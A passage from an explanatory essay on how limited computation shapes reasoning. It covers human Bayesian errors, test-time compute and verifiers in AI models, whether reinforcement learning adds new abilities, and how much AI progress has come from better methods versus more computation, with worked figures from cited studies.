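Vul and colleagues assume that people can already draw samples from the correct posterior, which is often the hardest part of the problem. Their result therefore explains why a mind with a good method can stop early, but not how people acquire one.

Drawing few samples also makes it easy to overlook rare disasters. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a serious accident, a person who imagines ten drives has a 0.1% chance of thinking of an accident. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that extreme events come to mind easily because people would otherwise overlook them. Judging by whatever comes to mind may be a sensible use of limited time, though it is usually considered irrational. A person who thinks of disasters more often than they happen will exaggerate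 their probability unless the person corrects for this, but is less likely to ignore the outcome that matters most.

### Learning which information to ignore

People make systematic errors even in problems small enough to solve with a few arithmetic steps. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read a description of a man drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. Some were told that the group had 30 engineers, others that it had 70. The average answer was 50% with 30 engineers and 55% with 70. By Bayes' rule, someone who answered 50% with 30 engineers should answer 84% with 70.

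Kahneman and Tversky's participants barely used the prior, an error that psychologists call base rate neglect. In other experiments, people use the evidence too little. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, describes both errors with a formula that economists had used before:

estimated posterior ∝ likelihood^a × prior^b.

A Bayesian has a = b = 1. A smaller a means that the person under-uses the evidence, and a smaller b that they under-use the prior. In the clinic example, where 1% of patients have an infection and a fever is 18 times as likely with it as without, these weights lead to very different diagnoses:

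| Weight on the evidence, a | Weight on the prior, b | Estimated probability of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4% |

In many experiments, participants know the proportion of red and blue balls in each of two urns, see some balls drawn from one urn, and judge which urn it is. A meta-analysis that Dasgupta discusses found that a, the weight on the evidence, is usually below 1 in these tasks. This weight tends to be lower when participants see more balls and when the urns are easier to tell apart. The weight on the prior is also generally between 0 and 1.

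Slow processing alone doesn't explain why people sometimes neglect the prior and sometimes the evidence. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues propose that the brain uses a form of amortised inference, trained on past questions. Because its capacity is limited, it becomes more accurate on the kinds of question it meets often than on others. For example, if the evidence has usually been enough to determine the answer, the brain learns to give the prior little weight.

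They modelled this with a small neural network that takes in the prior, the likelihoods and the data, passes them through a narrow middle layer, and outputs a posterior. For the urn problems, the middle layer had only two units, and they trained the network on the questions from 15 published experiments. They trained it to match the exact posterior as closely as possible and never fitted it to people's answers. They report that the theory explains when people under-use the prior and when they under-use the evidence.

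The best test was a new experiment, described in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), that varied the mix of questions. Some people practised on questions where the evidence was very informative and the base rates were not. They in effect learned to ignore base rates, and made errors on later questions where base rates mattered. People who had practised on informative base rates and weak evidence showed the opposite pattern, making errors when the evidence was informative.

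This is stronger evidence about approximation than the nicotine studies provide, because the experimenters reversed the direction of an error by changing what people had practised. Each question supplied its own base rate, so a participant who applied Bayes' rule afresh to each one would have had no reason to carry over a habit from earlier questions. The reversal would be hard to explain by neural speed.

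Limited computation still matters in the theory. If the brain had unlimited capacity, it wouldn't need to share anything between questions, and frequent questions wouldn't distort its answers to rare ones. According to the theory, people make errors because their capacity is limited, and their experience determines which errors they make. The experiment used simple problems with stated probabilities, so it doesn't show how much of people's difficulty with medicine or politics has the same cause.

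Dasgupta and colleagues apply the idea to belief bias, the tendency to reason worse when a conclusion or a premise is hard to believe. For example, someone whose inference has adapted to realistic numbers tends to do badly on a problem in which half of all people have had pneumonia, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

### Can a resource limit explain any error?

A common objection to resource-rational accounts is that a researcher can start from any mistake and invent a limit that makes it look sensible. The formula with the weights a and b makes this easy to do. Suppose a person in the clinic example answers 40% instead of 15%. One theorist can say that the person uses the evidence fully but gives the prior a weight of 0.72, and another that the person uses the prior fully but gives the evidence a weight of 1.45. Both explanations fit the answer perfectly, and both theorists could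 think of a reason why a brain with limited resources would work that way.

More data can distinguish the two accounts. If the same person gets a problem with a prior of 10% instead of 1%, the first account predicts an answer of 79% and the second predicts 88%. The objection is therefore strongest when an account explains a single error, and weaker when the same weights have to fit many answers.

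Bayesian explanations without any resource limit have the same weakness. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people respond to recommendations from an AI system, points out that if a researcher can choose the likelihoods freely, Bayes' rule can take a person from any prior to any posterior, as long as neither is zero or one. But a prior of zero can never rise, so a person who starts out certain and then changes their mind a good deal can't be following the rule.

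The discipline has to come from restricting what the theorist may assume. One way is to derive the weights from a stated limit. Liu cites a 2026 paper by the psychologists Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, *Computation-limited Bayesian updating*, which gives a resource-rational analysis of approximate inference. A simple, standard way to write a limit on updating is to suppose that moving away from the prior takes effort. The reasoner then chooses the distribution q that makes

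−Σ q(h) ln P(d | h) + λ × D(q ‖ prior)

as small as possible. The first term is small if q favors hypotheses that fit the data, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior, multiplied by an effort factor λ. The solution is

q(h) ∝ P(d | h)^(1/λ) × P(h).

If λ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. If λ = 2, the evidence gets a weight of 0.5, and the estimate in the clinic example falls to 4%. The weight on the prior is 1 for every value of λ. This kind of limit can therefore explain why people under-use evidence in the urn experiments, but not why they neglected the number of engineers. Explaining both requires a further, explicit assumption.

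A theorist can also fix the model before looking at people's errors. Dasgupta kept the network's size and training details the same for almost all the experiments, and the main predictions concern the direction of an effect, not its exact size. That leaves less room for adjustment, though some remains. Dasgupta chose the architecture partly for convenience, and directional predictions are easier to get right than numerical ones. The experiment with different mixes of questions is the more convincing reply because the researchers manipulated the supposed cause and the errors changed as predicted.

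It also helps to check that a proposed shortcut saves work. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) models people who follow only some of the connections between events when they update their beliefs. Leaving out connections usually saves a lot of work, because the reasoner has fewer variables to consider together. But such a reasoner sometimes forgets a variable and has to process it again later, so the saving is not guaranteed.

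Some critics think that these models misdescribe the mind even if they fit. Vul and colleagues quote Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, who wrote in 2008 that they would have accepted a model with 20 samples per person as a version of the Bayesian account, but that a model with two samples seemed to them a different kind of theory. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, makes a related argument about people's intuitions in physics. In one well-known model, people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running a rough simulation, which its designers estimated they do between three and seven times. A physicist would use far more runs. Levy argues that the method counts as an approximation in physics because enough runs bring it as close as anyone likes to the right answer, and that this reason doesn't apply if people stop after a handful.

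The errors can be serious. In one experiment that Levy discusses, people judged a tower more likely to collapse with its red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than to collapse at all, though the more specific outcome can't be the more probable one. Other researchers explain this by proposing that people simulate only part of the scene. Levy accepts that such explanations may be correct, but denies that they make the judgement rational. He thinks resource-rational analysis replaces the question of what a person ought to believe with the question of how to use a limited mind well.

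Levy's argument is a good reason not to call people rational just because a model with limits fits their behavior. It is a weaker objection to using the same models to find out what limits people, since that only requires knowing how accuracy changes when people get more time, more practice or a better strategy.

Vul and colleagues' account could be tested directly by giving people a long series of choices within a fixed total time, where each choice takes five seconds to carry out. Lengthening this to 100 seconds, without letting people think about the next choice in the meantime, should raise the best number of imagined states from one to about nine. Multiplying every gain and loss by ten should leave that number unchanged, because the value of the time spent thinking rises by the same factor. If people thought harder for larger stakes and ignored the delay, a limit on time alone would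 not explain why they usually stop so soon.

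## What does extra computation do for an AI model that is otherwise left unchanged?

Researchers can get closer to testing speed alone with an AI model than with people, because it is hard to give people more time without also changing how they think. The model's weights stay fixed after training, so researchers can let the same model use ten or a thousand times more computation on a question and see whether its answers improve. The computation a trained model uses to answer questions is called test-time computation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using more of it from test-time learning, in which the model's weights or stored memory change while it is in use.

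A model can use extra computation in several ways. It can answer the same question many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. It can write a longer chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A program around the model can also search for a solution by prompting the model for candidates, checking them and prompting it to try again.

Much of this research follows a 2024 paper by Charlie Snell and colleagues on when test-time computation helps more than a bigger model. According to Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Snell and colleagues found that on many tasks, a smaller model with more test-time computation did better than a larger model that answered once.

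### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.002% | about 3 million |

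If a model solves a problem with a small probability p on each attempt, it needs roughly 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of solving it at least once. A machine a thousand times faster can therefore solve problems on which the model succeeds a thousand times less often. But as with the sum over unseen causes, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially, in this case with the number of steps in the solution. A model that gets each step right half the time completes ten steps correctly about once in a thousand attempts and twenty about once in a million, so the thousandfold speed-up adds only ten steps.

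A modest improvement in the model can have the same effect as a large increase in computation. If the model gets each step right 70% of the time instead of 50%, its success rate on a twenty-step task rises about 800-fold. A better procedure can do even more. If a verifier can check each step as soon as the model writes it, the model with 50% accuracy needs about two tries per step, or 40 in all, instead of about a million complete attempts.

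The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using it with an average success rate overestimates how many problems a model will solve. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on half of a test's problems and never on the other half. Its average is 10%, but 20 attempts will solve about 49% of the problems, not the 88% that the formula gives for the average. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore models how success rates vary between problems instead of using only the average.

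### Picking the right answer

The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if something can identify the right answer. Without a verifier, a common method is majority voting, which chooses the most common answer. As with Bostrom's poodles, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the attempts share. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right about 25% and 2% of the time.

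*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tests ways to improve on majority voting in AIMO 3, a contest with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and a five-hour limit on one graphics chip. The open model gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts at each problem and could run code. A vote that gave more weight to confident attempts chose the answer. This method solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs.

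Nitarach then gave the attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and varied how random they were. No change reliably beat the original system. Telling the model to write code first solved 41 problems on the first run, but only 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. Changing the model mattered much more:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Success rate per attempt | Problems solved |
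|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 69% | 39.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 54% | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 61% | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 52% | 26 |

In the last row, the time limit stayed the same, so each of the 32 attempts had less time and was more often wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that extra computation is harmful. Extra operations don't explain most of the larger model's advantage. It uses about 1.4 times as many parameters per token as the smaller model but stores almost six times as many, so its advantage probably comes mainly from what it learned in training.

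The results of identical runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and Nitarach ran most of the alternatives only once, so a real gain of one or two problems could have gone unnoticed. Nitarach explains the failure by saying that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, so different instructions couldn't make them more independent. This explanation is also doubtful, because the formula used to estimate the correlation always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, however many are right. All 19 estimates were therefore bound to be negative, and they provide no evidence about correlation.

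A good verifier could have improved the score. The contest's hosts estimated that gpt-oss-120b would solve about 45.5 of the 50 private problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. Nitarach attributes a loss of six problems to imperfect selection, which fits the average score of 39.3 but not the best run of 42, which the paper uses for comparison. Some of the gap also arises because the estimate allows 20 attempts, while the runs used eight.

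Even an imperfect verifier can be useful. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark from the same series as the ARC-AGI-3 games, gives about three examples of how a grid of colors changes, and the solver must work out how a new grid would change. A system can test a candidate program on the examples, although a program that passes may still fail on the new grid. Moghe and Chin tested the model DeepSeek V3.2 on 400 of these puzzles, and it solved 15.5% when it answered directly. In their best system, the model looks for patterns, turns them into programs, tests the programs, and can look for new patterns when they fail. With the same weights and two submissions per puzzle, it solved 67.25%, at 62 cents a puzzle. The gain reflects both a better procedure and extra computation, since the direct answers used much less.

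A simpler version of the system couldn't go back for new patterns. It chose among candidate programs by testing them on the examples, which worked about 95% as well as a perfect choice would have. Generating more programs from the same patterns soon stopped helping, since extra attempts are less useful when they all start from the same wrong idea. Letting the model look for new patterns raised the share of puzzles solved by almost ten percentage points.

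### Thinking longer about facts

Extra reasoning can't give a model a fact it never learned. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them look anything up, and varied how long the models reasoned. Most did not become consistently more accurate with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to medium improved its accuracy by three to five percentage points on multi-step questions, but raising it to high brought no further gain. The two Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than six points on one test, mainly because the lowest reasoning limit had cut them off before they finished.

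Longer reasoning often led to more false answers. On one test, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. Much of the increase came from questions the models had declined to answer when they reasoned for less time. For gpt-oss-20b, such questions accounted for 95% of the new errors on the same test. In one case, the model began by guessing that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly confident of the date.

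Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what reasoning can add. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model, and R the final response after any amount of sampling or reasoning. Then

I(A : R | c) ≤ I(A : M | c).

This is the data-processing inequality with the trained model in the place of the data. If the question has m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

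accuracy ≤ (I(A : M | c) + 1) / log₂ m,

with information measured in bits. Suppose that a model's weights contain one bit of information about an obscure person's birthday. With 365 possible days, it can name the right one at most about 23% of the time, however long it thinks. The bound is loose. With no information at all, it still allows 12%, although a blind guess would be right only 0.3% of the time.

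The theorem holds for any fixed model that uses no outside source, so it also applies to models newer than the 14 in the experiments, which all date from 2025. But it doesn't limit how well a model can do on questions whose answers follow from the question itself, as in mathematics, where the model may need only more computation.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference by testing GPT-5 mini on questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more test-time computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its wrong answers. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points. The theorem alone doesn't prove that the model lacked the facts, since its weights might contain some that it failed to recall even with the extra reasoning.

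### More training or more attempts?

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it between training a model and running it. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6PD operations, and making N attempts takes about 2PN operations for each token of the answer. A smaller model can therefore make more attempts for the same computation. Roberts and colleagues fitted a formula for the error that remains:

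error = E + A/P^α + B/D^β + G/N^γ.

E is the error that remains however much of each resource is added, and the other letters are constants estimated from test results. In the formula, model size, training data and attempts can make up for one another, but each has diminishing returns.

According to a widely used rule from 2022, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues found that a developer who plans to sample repeatedly from a model should train a much smaller one on much more text. Their experiments included LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The token and attempt counts below follow from their computation limits.

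| | Best model near the usual rule | Best smaller model, trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 455 million | 37 million |
| Training tokens | about 9 billion | about 115 billion |
| Attempts | about 2 | about 27 |
| At least one success | 27.3% | 49.9% |

Both models had the same limits on training and test-time computation, so the improvement came from how the developers used that computation. The smaller models also did better on the other seven tasks, but on five of the eight tasks even they succeeded less than 10% of the time. These success rates apply only if a verifier picks out any right answer. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the result to the largest systems is a long extrapolation.

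Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. A model learns from examples to predict a number. It then draws N guesses from its posterior prediction, and a judge chooses the guess closest to what the judge considers right. If the judge is perfect and N is large, the average squared error is about

(π s² / N²) × exp(Δ² / s²),

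where s is the spread of the guesses and Δ is the distance from their centre to the truth. Doubling the number of guesses divides this error by four. If the model has already seen plenty of data, more training examples hardly change the error, so extra guesses are the better use of computation.

Training can still matter more than extra guesses because of the exponential factor. This factor equals 1 if the guesses centre on the truth, but rises to about 8,100 if their centre is three spreads away, and the model then needs 90 times as many guesses to reach the same accuracy. In that case, training that moves the centre closer to the truth could help as much as a 90-fold speed-up. Halder and Pehlevan also find that the advantage of extra guesses shrinks as the task gets harder, which in their model means noisier data.

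When a poor judge chooses among a model's guesses, extra guesses can make the result worse. Suppose the truth is 100, the guesses typically miss it by 10 in either direction, and the judge scores answers near 115 highest. As the number of guesses grows, the chosen one gets closer to 115, until its error is 15. Halder and Pehlevan saw a similar effect when a small language model judged another model's answers to school mathematics problems. Results improved at first as the number of samples grew, then got worse. With a much better judge, the error kept falling almost steadily.

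### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a verifier marks the answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. This changes the model's weights, so it doesn't test the effect of extra computation alone. But if training only raises the likelihood of answers the model could already produce, enough sampling from the original model should produce them too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes whether training does only this as unresolved.

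Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved by a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points higher before training than after.

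For example, suppose an original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average success rate from 5% to 40%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained one solves only the first.

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school problems, the original model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems,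 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the original model did so for five of the six clear cases. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, although the AIME sample is tiny.

Other results suggest that the original models already had the abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weak evidence about hard problems, because the model's average success rate on these 29 was 23.5% per attempt before training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of an original model's response can bring its performance close to that of the trained version.

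*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses extra computation instead of training. Its method, power sampling, favors whole responses that are already likely under the original model by raising their probabilities to a power. For example, a power of four changes the probabilities of two possible responses from 60% and 40% to about 84% and 16%. The paper reports that power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kind of task used in training, and sometimes beat it on other tasks.

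The method did much worse in later experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On an easier mathematics test, it raised three models' scores by only two to four points, leaving them well behind their trained versions. Zhang and colleagues also tried several changes to a model with four billion parameters on 120 AIME problems:

| How the answers were produced | Success rate per attempt |
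|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model with power sampling at selected points | 9.8% |
| Original model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original model, using the trained model's choice at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

In the fourth row, the trained model supplied a token only where its first choice differed from the original model's. This recovered about nine-tenths of the improvement from training. With 256 attempts each, the combination solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, though the combination used more computation per attempt because both models had to run. When the original model used its own first choice at those points, it succeeded only 14.7% of the time, so the trained model's choices themselves were important.

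The fourth row supports both sides of the dispute. The original model wrote 96% of the text, so it already had most of the skills the solutions required. But a typical response contained about 250 borrowed tokens. If the original model had a 50% chance of making each of those choices by itself, it would make all of them about once in 10⁷⁵ attempts. Few of the choices can be essential, since the original model solved 30% of the problems within 16 attempts on its own. Still, a correct solution may be among a model's possible responses but far too improbable to find by sampling. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, choosing tokens at random would also find a correct solution eventually.

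Controlled experiments provide more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that controlled what models had seen before reinforcement learning. The trained models solved problems that the originals couldn't solve in 128 attempts, but only under two conditions. The earlier training had to cover the task thinly enough to leave room for improvement, and the practice problems had to be neither too easy nor too hard. This could explain why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities, since ordinary mathematics and programming are already common in the text that models learn from. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports that after progress seemed to have stopped, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it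 interprets as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

Most of these studies used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show what much longer training does for the largest systems. On the tests they used, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach. This is still valuable, because if training raises the success rate on a kind of problem from 1% to 50%, one attempt afterwards is as likely to succeed as 69 attempts before. In this respect, reinforcement learning resembles amortised inference. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new patterns of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's answers, which supply information that its own attempts don't contain.

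### When extra attempts pay off

Extra attempts help most when a model's success rate is not close to 0% or 100%. With a perfect verifier, 20 attempts raise a success rate of 0.1% by only about two percentage points, and a rate of 95% by at most five. The gain is largest, about 81 points, when the model succeeds about 15% of the time. With more attempts, the gain peaks at a lower initial success rate. The extreme case is a model with unlimited attempts, which Achille and Soatto call a savant and which needs no understanding.

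How reliable the verifier has to be depends on the same success rate. Suppose that it approves every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the model keeps trying until an answer passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the approved answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If the verifier approves 1% of wrong answers, an approved answer is right 92% of the time when the model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, but only 9% of the time when it succeeds on 0.1%. Running the model faster produces an approved answer sooner but doesn't make it more likely to be right. For more than 90% of approved answers to be right on the harder problem, the verifier would have to approve no more than about one wrong answer in 10,000. A sound proof checker can meet that standard, but a language model that judges arguments by how convincing they look may not.

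## Has progress in AI come from more computation or from better methods?

Experiments on finished models leave out how those models were developed. Over seventy years of AI research, computers have become enormously faster and researchers have kept changing their methods. That history is the longest record of what computation and better methods can do, but it is hard to interpret because both improved at the same time.

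### The case for computation

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, blamed AI's disappointing progress on slow machines. He estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as edge detection, each on a million-point image. A PDP-10, a research computer of the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought electronics could close a gap of about this size within a decade. He concluded, "With enough power anything will fly," comparing AI to aviation, where inventors with weak engines had struggled to get off the ground.

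Hans Moravec wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. The AI pioneer John McCarthy called this "simply false" in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, less than two days, so anyone who had a brute-force method for vision could demonstrate it slowly. McCarthy was not sure that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, but he thought existing computers could reach it with good enough programs.

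Bostrom's poodles had the same weakness, since speed helps only someone who already has the right program. But this objection doesn't apply to Moravec's other argument, that faster machines let researchers try previously impractical schemes and use the results to improve them. McCarthy acknowledged that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase.

With four more decades of evidence, Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but that progress then levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human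 vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of describing shapes.

To see how this could mislead researchers, imagine an expert-designed program that scores 60 on some test and gains one point each time computation doubles. A general learning program scores 50 but gains three points per doubling. The learning program catches up after five doublings. If computation doubles every two years, the expert-designed program stays ahead for a decade, which is longer than most research projects last.

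The choice of method still matters in Sutton's argument. Search and learning are themselves methods, and in his examples they won because they could use more computation than their rivals could. Sutton also writes that such methods must "find good approximations", and wants machines instead of people to look for them. The essay therefore supports the raw-computation position mainly if the computation used to find a method is counted. Its evidence is a handful of well-known successes, and Sutton doesn't try to measure how much the methods and the computation each contributed to them.

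### Measuring methods in units of computation

Researchers now compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an old method A needs C operations and a new method A′ needs C / f(C) to match it, the gain is f(C). For example, if A needs 10²⁰ operations and A′ needs 10¹⁹, the gain is 10. Like Russell and Subramanian's constant k, the gain is how many times faster a computer would have to be to make up for using the weaker method.

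In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from data on hundreds of language models that better methods had reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, between 2012 and 2023. The computation used for training grew by a factor of about ten million, or seven orders of magnitude, over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would then account for 4.3 of the 11.3 orders of magnitude of progress, or nearly two-fifths. This calculation is valid only if a better method gives the same gain at every computing budget.

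### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They changed one component at a time in a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

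| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting the step size separately for each parameter during training | 1.67 |
| A newer way of representing the order of words | 1.44 |
| A newer formula for each artificial neuron's output | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

These gains are small, and combining them in one model yields less than their product. Going from an LSTM, the older design, to a modern transformer gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times. Testing parts one by one therefore exaggerates how much each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since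 the 7.9 comes from fitted curves and individual training runs give 5.9.

Some inventions were hard to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their parameters for each token), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

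### An advantage that grows with the budget

The next experiment compared the two designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. In both cases, the loss closely followed the curve

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where C is the number of training operations and A is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

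That small difference has a large effect. Halving the removable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times more computation with a transformer and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM, so each halving makes the transformer's advantage 18 times larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer at the easiest target that Gundlach and colleagues compared, and 29 times as much at a harder one. A transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so those improvements barely changed how the design scales.

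The benefit of dividing computation better between parameters and data also grows with the budget. An influential rule from 2020 favored large models, and the 2022 rule that replaced it calls for much more data. With 1.3 × 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the old rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The formula they use for the newer rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and developers using it could match the old rule's result with 3.7 times less computation. Gundlach and colleagues don't know which rule each developer followed.

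They then extended the curves to the 2023 budget. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the new division of computation for a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else for a 2.6-fold gain. Together these multiply to about 3,360. The first two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help much less on a small budget. The estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, and the difference could come from better data, inventions that nobody tested, or errors in either figure.

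The weak point is the extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used at most about 10¹⁷ operations and the conclusion about 2023 requires the curves to stay straight over five further orders of magnitude. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, calls this "heroically extrapolating". Changing the difference between the exponents by up to 25% moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the results at 10¹⁶ operations. The two changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so that conclusion is more secure than the total. It could still be wrong if large LSTMs have better settings that nobody has looked for.

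A larger experiment could check this. The fitted curves predict that training with 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of the 2023 budget, would give a loss of about 3.7 for an LSTM and 3.1 for a transformer. A much smaller measured gap would undermine the estimate.

### Why the shares don't add up

If the curves do hold, asking what percentage of progress came from methods has no single answer. Take a developer who switches from an LSTM to a transformer and also raises the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10²² operations. An LSTM would need about 3.2 billion times the original budget to match the result. The method's part in that factor depends on which change one counts first:

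| Order of the changes | Gain from the method | Gain from computation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget, then transformer | 3,200 | 1 million |
| Transformer, then larger budget | 15 | 210 million |

On a logarithmic scale, the method's share is 37% if the larger budget is counted first and 12% if the transformer is counted first. Neither order is more correct, because the larger budget and the transformer are what economists call complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. If they were simple substitutes, as assumed in the 2024 estimate, the order would make no difference.

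The size of the transformer's lead over the LSTM also depends on the unit. The lead in loss is about 0.56 at both budgets, but that improvement is equivalent to far more computation at the larger budget because lowering an already low loss takes so many operations.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on which type of model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains mixture-of-experts transformers on a growing budget without inventing anything. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so it shows no growth relative to them.

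An earlier paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), assumed that better methods multiply everybody's computation by the same factor of 2.8 a year. It predicted that models trained on small budgets would eventually come close to the best ones, because extra computation has diminishing returns. The later experiments undermine that assumption. With 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the period, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give in ten years. A small developer would then benefit much less from new methods than the prediction requires.

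### Better data

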